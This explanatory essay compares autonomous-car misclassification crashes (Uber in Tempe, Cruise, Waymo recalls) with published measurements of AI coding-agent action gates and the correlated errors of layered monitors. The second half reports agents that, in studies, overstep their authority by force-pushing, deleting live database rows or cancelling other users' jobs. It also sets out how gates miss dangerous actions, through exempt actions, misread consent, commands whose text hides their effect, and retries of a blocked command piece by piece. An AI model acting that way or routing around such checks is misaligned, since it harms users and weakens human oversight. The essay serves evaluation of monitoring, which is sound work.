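Driverless cars have now driven far enough on public roads for rare failures to happen, and some of the failures in the United States are publicly documented. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes using the vehicles' logs. A company that finds a safety defect must file a notice, called a Part 573 report, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. The company writes the notice itself, usually in a few pages, and often leaves the space for the cause blank.

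### The changing labels in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel, but the software was driving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's log.

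| Seconds before impact | Reported class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
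| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors detected the pedestrian about 107 m away and tracked her until the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. To predict an object's path, the software combined its previous positions with a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Whenever her class changed, the software discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. A single position gives no speed or direction, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough for the software to record several new positions, it gave her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane she was crossing. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction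 placed her outside the car's path.

Because the software tied an object's history to its label, a wrong label led to a wrong prediction. The pedestrian's successive positions showed that something was moving across the road, regardless of how it was classified. Piazzoni and colleagues produced much the same failure in simulation by making driving software repeatedly lose track of a jaywalker.

Even if Uber's software had classified the pedestrian correctly, she might still have been killed. The software did not assign a goal, such as crossing the street, to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. A single correct label among the wrong ones would have reset the movement history again. The NTSB is also not fully consistent about why the correct label never appeared. In one passage it links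 this to the lack of a crosswalk, while in another it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for jaywalking. It is therefore unclear how much of the failure was due to the classifier and how much to the design of the system around it.

### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If the limits still made the collision unavoidable after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before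 the car hit her at 63 km/h.

Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because of concern about false alarms. That concern was reasonable, since Cruise, another driverless-car company, later issued a recall over unexpected braking (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*). But Uber's design reduced false alarms by relying on a person to respond to real hazards.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each delay mattered. The car needed about 42 m to stop within Uber's braking limits, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at any time in the first 3.4 seconds after detection would have let it stop in time. When the software identified the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian. Braking within Uber's limits without the one-second pause would have lowered the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. The Tempe police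 calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m, but with a 0.2-second lag before the brakes took effect, it would have hit her at about 23 km/h.

The car, a Volvo, also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Braking promptly and hard would often have given her time to walk clear.

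The operator was the last safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked the video from inside its cars.

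The statement of probable cause does not mention misclassification. The investigators expected an experimental system to misclassify things, and they faulted Uber for not preparing for it. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking, removed the pause and left Volvo's braking on. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Because several things had changed at once, the simulation cannot show which changes allowed the car to stop in time.

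### One wrong label in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the driverless car steered right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian, who was on the ground. It then stopped.

A different classifier, a subsystem of Cruise's software, then judged the type of collision from features such as where the impact was and who was involved. Based on that judgment, the car would either pull over out of traffic, as it did after many collisions, or stay where it was. In this case, the subsystem wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian forward.

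Pulling over is a sensible response to a sideswipe, so the controller responded correctly to the class it received. Unlike in Tempe, a single wrong label was enough to cause the unsafe maneuver, and no later check stopped the car. Cruise listed the cause as "not reported", so it is unclear whether the sensors supplied poor data or the subsystem misclassified good data.

Weighing the harm of each possible mistake suggests that a car should stay still after a collision that leaves a pedestrian on the ground, a safeguard that would not need a better classifier. Staying still unnecessarily blocks a lane for a while, whereas pulling over with someone under the car can kill them. If the second mistake is 10,000 times as harmful, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in 10,000. Just after such a collision, the chance is far higher than that.

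Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that the updated version would have kept the car still.

### Perception, planning or maps

Some of the recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, concern cars that had detected the hazard correctly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that might slow down without stopping after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. Better detection alone would not fix this, because the error was in how the cars responded to what they detected.

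The school-bus recall is harder to classify. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that its cars stopped, or began to, but then drove on while the signals were still active. The cars had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users intended, and the new version sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus, so the car moved off to let the bus go.

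An engineer would call this a prediction or planning error, because the car had recognised the bus. But it has the same structure as a misclassification, because the car applied a reasonable rule to a wrong judgement about whether the bus was trying to move. It also shows how a software update can introduce an error across a whole fleet. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

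Two months later, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, this time apparently because a person gave it the wrong label. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question of whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its report does not explain the worker's mistake.

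In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the 2025 software fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the review, so most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if it had halved their rate.

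The recalls over freeway construction zones leave the most doubt about what went wrong. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events from that spring. In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into construction zones. That is a perception error, but the closures were planned in advance, so better map information could also have kept the cars away. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which would be a planning error, "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception error. It is unclear whether one or both occurred. Waymo's fix addressed both and improved its handling of planned closures, so even if the fix worked completely, that would not show what caused the events.

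Waymo had installed the fix by the end of June, but it did not fully work. Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways after three cars entered an active construction closure on 5 November. Waymo then stopped its freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November it still had no permanent fix, and the public accounts do not establish whether the original fault remained or a new one had appeared.

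The 13 events in the spring happened on only three days, seven of them on 18 May. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same construction site, so the events are not independent.

### Comparing the cases with the injury figures

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, driven up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gave the company's earlier figure of 80%. Waymo produced both figures itself, and they depend on its estimate of the human injury-crash rate for similar driving. If the true human rate were a third lower than Waymo assumed, the reduction would still be 73%. Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers only if the assumed rate were more than five times too high.

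The recalls are consistent with this. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn lane closures, so those events do not add to the count of injury crashes. They could still be dangerous, since a car that enters an empty closed lane may hit a worker the next time. California's regulator acted on that possibility and called the freeway service an "imminent hazard".

The 82% figure also combines different roads and software versions, so a problem in one setting may not show up in it. The data end before the autumn freeway incidents, and they cover too few miles for a precise comparison of deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so at the national average only about three would occur over the distance Waymo analysed.

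Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows that past results can give little warning of a design flaw. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which the software was driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car, and none of the other four involved hitting a pedestrian. Those figures did not reveal that the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, but an engineer could have found this by examining the design.

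Case reports cannot show how often errors occur or how often they cause harm. Waymo's twelve citations for passing school buses are hard to interpret without knowing how many school buses its cars encountered, or how many human drivers illegally passed on the same roads. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles also passed the bus. Investigators and regulators mostly hear about errors that led to a crash, a citation or a complaint. Uber's software may have changed its labels for thousands of other people whom the cars did not hit, and the Tempe report cannot show what share of such errors were harmless.

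The companies' logs could supply some of that missing information. After the San Francisco collision, Cruise searched its past driving data and ran simulations to find out when the same fault could recur. The search took about three weeks, partly because such circumstances were rare.

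## What measurements of AI action gates show

A coding agent's gate is easier to test than a car on a public road because testers can give it thousands of commands already labelled safe or dangerous and count its errors without putting anyone at risk. Anthropic has published several of these error counts for Claude Code's auto mode, and two groups of university researchers have run their own tests. The results look contradictory, since auto mode missed 11% of dangerous actions in one test and 81% in another.

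### How auto mode reaches a verdict

The classifier reviews web requests, changes outside the project folder and most shell commands, but most reads and edits inside the folder skip it. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can also exempt actions from review with narrow rules, such as permission to run one particular test command. Auto mode ignores broader rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier.

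Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs before deciding to give the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Adding the agent's explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at judging cases in which the agent had overstepped. Giving it only the commands produced the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block an action when uncertain. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and either confirms or lifts the block. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower, more expensive second stage runs only occasionally.

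A blocked agent can try another approach, but auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

### Anthropic's first figures

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026.

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 actions that agents took while working for Anthropic employees. The miss rates come from 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do something dangerous that the employee had not authorised.

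The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also allowed about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, then over a million actions the second stage would prevent about 81,000 wrong blocks and let 104 more dangerous actions run. That is roughly 780 wrong blocks avoided for each extra dangerous action, so the second stage is worth having if a typical dangerous action does less than 780 times as much harm as a wrong block. If a wrong block wastes a minute, the limit is harm equal to 13 hours of wasted time. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the limit would be ten times higher.

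The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because it is based on only 52 cases. If 17% means 9 misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% is not a whole number of cases (3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%), so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Repeated runs would reduce noise in the classifier's verdicts but would not add new cases.

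Anthropic found the 52 cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those were also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate in Anthropic's own work would be higher than 17%.

The 0.4% figure may understate the false-alarm rate among actions the classifier checked, because Anthropic does not say how many of the 10,000 actions skipped it. If half did, the rate among the rest would be 0.8%.

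Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds up over a session. If errors are independent and the gate reviews 26 actions per session, all of them safe, about 10% of sessions would still include a block. False alarms alone could therefore produce the figure that Anthropic's August 2026 announcement presents as evidence that the gate is doing useful work. The announcement reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included at least one block.

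### Recognised danger, misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified what was dangerous about the command but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code). The agent then force-pushes, which can overwrite the shared record of earlier changes. The classifier identifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the request as permission for it, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as covering the new one.

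Whether an object is a pedestrian does not depend on what the driver wants, but the same force-push can be dangerous in one session and what the user asked for in another. A classifier with more information about commands would still sometimes confuse the two cases. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Its documentation now describes a strict standard for consent. To lift a block, the user's message has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Telling the agent "you can force-push" is not enough. This rule should reduce misses, but it will also block some users who meant to give permission and will have to give it again.

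### People and the gate on the same commands

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was much safer than running an agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved every action by hand. In its August announcement, it argued that typical users are not that careful. They approve 97% of requests to run a command or take another action, yet reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe and a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. Measuring how often users catch dangerous commands requires a test that deliberately includes some.

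Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands. The table below is based on the published counts.

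| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the planted commands, and the gate blocked 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the gate missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain from combining them depends on how often they miss the same commands as well as on how good each is alone. The testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the planted commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed the same.

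A gap this large is not due to chance, but it may differ in ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, which probably made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it planted. If it reused a small set, the 1,053 verdicts are much weaker evidence about the gate than verdicts on 1,053 different commands would be.

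The miss rate of human review also varies, and people catch many more threats when they know to look for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a game in which players approve or block an agent's commands. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the share caught in Anthropic's trial. They also blocked many harmless commands, and rejected a routine one for deleting old build files 45% of the time.

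Anthropic's trial did not measure a false-alarm rate for either the testers or the gate, because it scored only the dangerous commands. A gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low false-alarm rate from March suggests that auto mode did not reach 89% by blocking commands indiscriminately, but the March rate comes from an earlier version and different commands.

The trial is good evidence that auto mode beats the half-attentive approval it usually replaces. It gives little information about how auto mode compares with an engineer who stops to think before changing a live database. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

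### Flagged sessions in real use

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

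Users chose their own mode, so this comparison was not randomised. Some may have switched to manual approval because they were about to work on a live database, where mistakes would do more damage in either mode. That would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The bias could also go the other way if people chose auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks, which gave the agent more chances to cause harm.

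The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic's announcement does not give the session counts needed to rule this out.

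Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these measurements, and it sells the product that does well in them. It did publish the unflattering 17% figure and explain what goes wrong. But outsiders cannot inspect its employees' or customers' sessions, so independent tests have to use artificial tasks.

### A test with ambiguous instructions

If misread consent is the usual cause of a miss, a test that makes consent hard to interpret should produce more misses. Ji, Li and colleagues built such a test in April 2026 and described it in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code four kinds of task: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting services, and deleting stored files. Each kind came in 32 versions, which varied in how explicit the wording was, how many targets the task covered and how much was at stake.

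In one version, the user remarks that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". This authorises the agent to cancel one job, but the cluster also holds jobs with very similar names, some belonging to other people. The agent worked in an isolated environment with simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that would change something. A fixed rule determined which targets each instruction covered. A language model used this rule to label each action as safe or dangerous, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 labels sampled.

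| | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Exempt from review | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode let 115 of the 142 dangerous actions run, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval about 74% to 87%). The classifier missed 70.3% of the 91 dangerous actions it judged. The other 51 never reached it. Auto mode exempts actions of their kind because they are usually routine and easy to reverse, but in this environment they could do the same damage as a command that needs review. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent used whatever tool was available and was not trying to evade the gate.

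The two sources of misses combine in a simple formula. Let $\kappa$ be the share of dangerous actions that reach the classifier, and $m$ its miss rate on those. All the dangerous actions that skip the classifier go ahead, so

$$\text{total miss rate} = (1-\kappa) + \kappa m$$

$\kappa$ is 91/142, or about 0.64, so the total miss rate is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.81. Improving only the classifier or only its coverage would still have left a high miss rate. Even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the dangerous actions in this test, and a classifier with the 17% miss rate from March would have missed 47%. If the existing classifier had judged every action, with the same miss rate on the extra ones, the total would have fallen only to 70%.

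A confusion matrix for the classifier doesn't measure the first term, just as testing a car's pedestrian detector only on front-camera images doesn't measure how often the car misses pedestrians approaching from the side. According to Anthropic's documentation from November, most of these actions are still exempt from the classifier, although changes to certain protected locations do go through it.

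In this test, the classifier also blocked 30% of the dangerous actions that it judged and 32% of the safe ones, so overall a block did not indicate danger. The 32% may be inflated, because the agent sometimes retried a blocked command piece by piece and each attempt was counted separately. Results also varied by chore. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 dangerous actions and only 6 of 57 safe ones, but it was much worse at telling them apart in the other three chores.

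The classifier probably performed poorly because safe and dangerous commands often differed only in the name of the target. Telling them apart requires information about who owns a job or which ticket it belongs to. The agent can look this up, but the classifier does not receive tool output. Withholding that output reduces accuracy most when safety depends on a fact that only the tools can supply.

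Auto mode became more cautious when more was at stake, but not more accurate. It blocked 12% of dangerous actions and 9% of safe ones in the low-stakes versions, and 25% of dangerous actions and 35% of safe ones in the high-stakes versions. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on and 38 with no gate at all, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why the miss rates do not contradict one another

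The tests used different sets of dangerous actions.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases that someone noticed | 17% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted prompts with clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, judged actions | 91 under ambiguous instructions | 70% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | The same 91, plus 51 exempt from review | 81% |

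A gate's miss rate is an average over the dangerous actions in the test. If a share $w_k$ of those actions are of kind $k$, and the gate misses a share $m_k$ of that kind, the overall miss rate is the sum of $w_k m_k$ over all kinds. The same gate can therefore have a different miss rate on a test with a different mix of dangerous actions.

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of blatant dangers (an invented figure) and 70% of cases in which consent is unclear. If 18% of the dangerous actions in a test have unclear consent, its overall miss rate is 0.82 × 5% + 0.18 × 70%, or about 17%. If only 9% do, the miss rate is about 11%. If all of them do, it is 70%. If 36% of the dangerous actions also skip the classifier, the total rises to 81%. A single gate could therefore produce every figure in the table.

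Anthropic's March results show the same effect in real data. The gate that missed 17% of the real cases missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company. With so few real cases, the difference between the 17% and the 11% from August could also be due to chance. Anthropic changed the classifier between those two tests, so even a clear difference would not show whether the gate had improved or the cases were easier.

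A miss rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the mix of cases. Ji and colleagues warn against applying their results to ordinary use, because they deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. It would be equally wrong to apply the 11% to a team that gives its agent vague instructions about shared servers. These rates also don't measure how often harm occurs, since that depends in part on how often the agent proposes something dangerous.

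### Commands whose text does not show their effect

Ji and colleagues' test made it hard to tell what the user had authorised, but it can be equally hard to tell what a command does. The command `make clean` runs whatever instructions a project keeps under that name, so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested how approval systems handle such commands.

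One evaluation used 102 tasks in which a harmless-sounding request leads the agent to run a tool that also destroys a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe versions. TS-Guard, a model trained to judge agents' actions, blocked it in 8.8% of each.

A classifier will block two cases equally often if they look identical to it, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate will add up to 100%, as they would if it blocked commands at random. The information that distinguishes the cases is lost before it reaches the classifier, as it is with the camera that cannot record a pedestrian in fog. For auto mode on the twins, the two rates add up to 100% (96.1% + 3.9%). Their sum was 102% on the actions that the classifier judged in Ji and colleagues' study, but only 17.4% in Anthropic's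 March figures.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI classifier model and a non-Anthropic agent model, so their figures describe auto mode's rules and design rather than the product Anthropic's customers use. A better classifier model could block more or fewer of these commands, but it could not tell the twins apart because the text is the same for both.

Their own system, Caper, supplies the missing information by first running each command in a sealed container with no network access. It records which files changed and what the command tried to contact, then gives that record to a model that decides whether to keep the result. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 1.0% of the matching safe tasks. The model's decision took about three seconds, and running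 the command this way added about half a second when Caper allowed it and a second and a half when Caper blocked it.

Without the record of a command's observed effects, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the model instead received a prediction of the effects, made by a model that had read the relevant files, harm fell to 3.9%, but the share of twins blocked stayed at 61.8%. With the observed effects, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and the model blocked 1.0% of the twins. The prediction left too much uncertainty for the model to approve most of the safe commands, and the observed effects removed that uncertainty.

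The differences were smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, which includes harms visible in the command itself. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval system, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the set of twins, so their results need the same caution as Anthropic's. Caper also cannot undo anything that leaves the container, and a command may behave differently the next time it runs. Observing a command's effects also does not show whether the user agreed to them, which was the usual problem in the misses Anthropic examined.

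### OpenAI's gate

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate called Auto-review, but fewer actions reach it. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands. Auto-review judges an action only when Codex asks to go beyond those limits, for example to use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

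According to OpenAI's product documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewing model receives the output of the agent's tools and can look up missing facts, although it rarely does. This could help with questions such as who owns a job, but it also exposes the reviewer to misleading text that auto mode's classifier would never receive.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, a miss rate of 9.7%. It approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved, so its false-alarm rate was about 0.9%, if those users were right. These figures do not show whether it is better or worse than auto mode, because the 9.7% comes from synthetic cases and Anthropic's 17% from real ones, and OpenAI's false-alarm rate covers only the actions that reached the reviewer. For example, the 7 refusals in the 10,000 actions above are 1% of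 the reviewed actions but 0.07% of the total.

Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests happen inside the project and would never reach Auto-review. In the coverage formula, $\kappa$ would be close to zero for those tasks. This is partly deliberate, since the sandbox is meant to limit the damage from unreviewed actions. The programmer Simon Willison favours the same kind of protection, in which agents run without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Commenting on Anthropic's August results, he accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the planted commands through. A sandbox restricts access to the network and to files elsewhere on the computer, but the agent can still destroy work in the project folder, where it needs permission to write.

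## Whether a monitor's errors are independent of other checks and of the agent

A gate that misses one dangerous command in ten is too weak to protect a company's only database, so engineers often add a second check. If each check misses 10% of dangerous commands and their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of them. This reduction depends on independence, as it does when a car classifies the same pedestrian repeatedly, but language models that judge the same command tend to make the same mistakes.

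### Rules, judges and joint misses

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested the multiplication argument on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One of the five checks was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models, called judges, which read the action and could allow it, allow it with a warning, block it or refer it to a human. In the table, a referral counts as a catch.

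| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The same judge appears in both rows. Of the 59 dangerous actions it missed, the other judge also missed 29, about half, while the rules missed 7 (12%), close to their usual rate. People's errors can also correlate with a gate's. In Anthropic's trial, the testers caught a smaller share of the commands the gate missed than of those it blocked.

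To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent checks would produce the observed joint miss rate. This number of "multiplication-equivalent layers" is

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

where $P$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two checks, the square root of their product). For the two judges, $g$ is 0.105 and $P$ is 0.052, so $n$ is −2.96 divided by −2.25, or about 1.3. Adding the second judge was worth about a third of an independent check. For the rules and the judge, $n$ is about 2.1. Two checks with equal miss rates that always missed the same actions would score 1. With unequal rates the minimum is higher, because the more accurate check limits the joint miss rate.

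Across all pairs, two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus a judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1. Using a different company's model made little difference. Pairing a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with each of the others gave about 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

A check's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, this time counting a referral as a miss, but every group of three judges already caught the additional actions these rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, but for each group of three judges, it caught two or three that the group had let through.

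Yang does not conclude that rules and judges err independently. There were only seven joint misses, so the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. The test Yang set in advance required that a miss by one check change the odds of a miss by the other by no more than a factor of two. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed, and three had too little data to pass even if their errors had been independent.

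The rules also had an advantage on most of the actions because their developers had tuned them on one of the three datasets and added rules after failures on another. On the third dataset, which the developers had held out, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. Even if its errors were fully independent of its partner's, a check with that miss rate would let through about half of the dangerous actions its partner missed. On another team's collection of risky shell scripts, where every check missed most cases, the errors of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

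None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, leaving only the judges to catch it.

A judge's miss rate also depends on how referrals to a human are counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If those count as caught, its miss rate is 1.4%, by far the lowest of any judge. If they do not, its miss rate is 9.8%, which is ordinary. Yang found that this choice reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred most often. A referral is a catch only if a person reviews it and makes the right decision, which the study did not measure.

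### Cases that are hard for every check

Two checks can miss the same commands even if their designers worked independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied a related problem, in which several teams independently write the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the results. They explained that the programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

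In terms of checks, let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen check misses dangerous command $x$. If two checks err independently on each command, the probability that both miss $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all dangerous commands gives

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the product of the average miss rates, and the second is the variance in difficulty across commands. Multiplying the miss rates therefore gives the right answer only if every command is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

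Suppose that checks miss 10% of dangerous commands with probability 0.8 and the other 90% with probability 0.02. Each check's overall miss rate is 9.8%, so multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 1.0%. The true rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.9 \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.064$$

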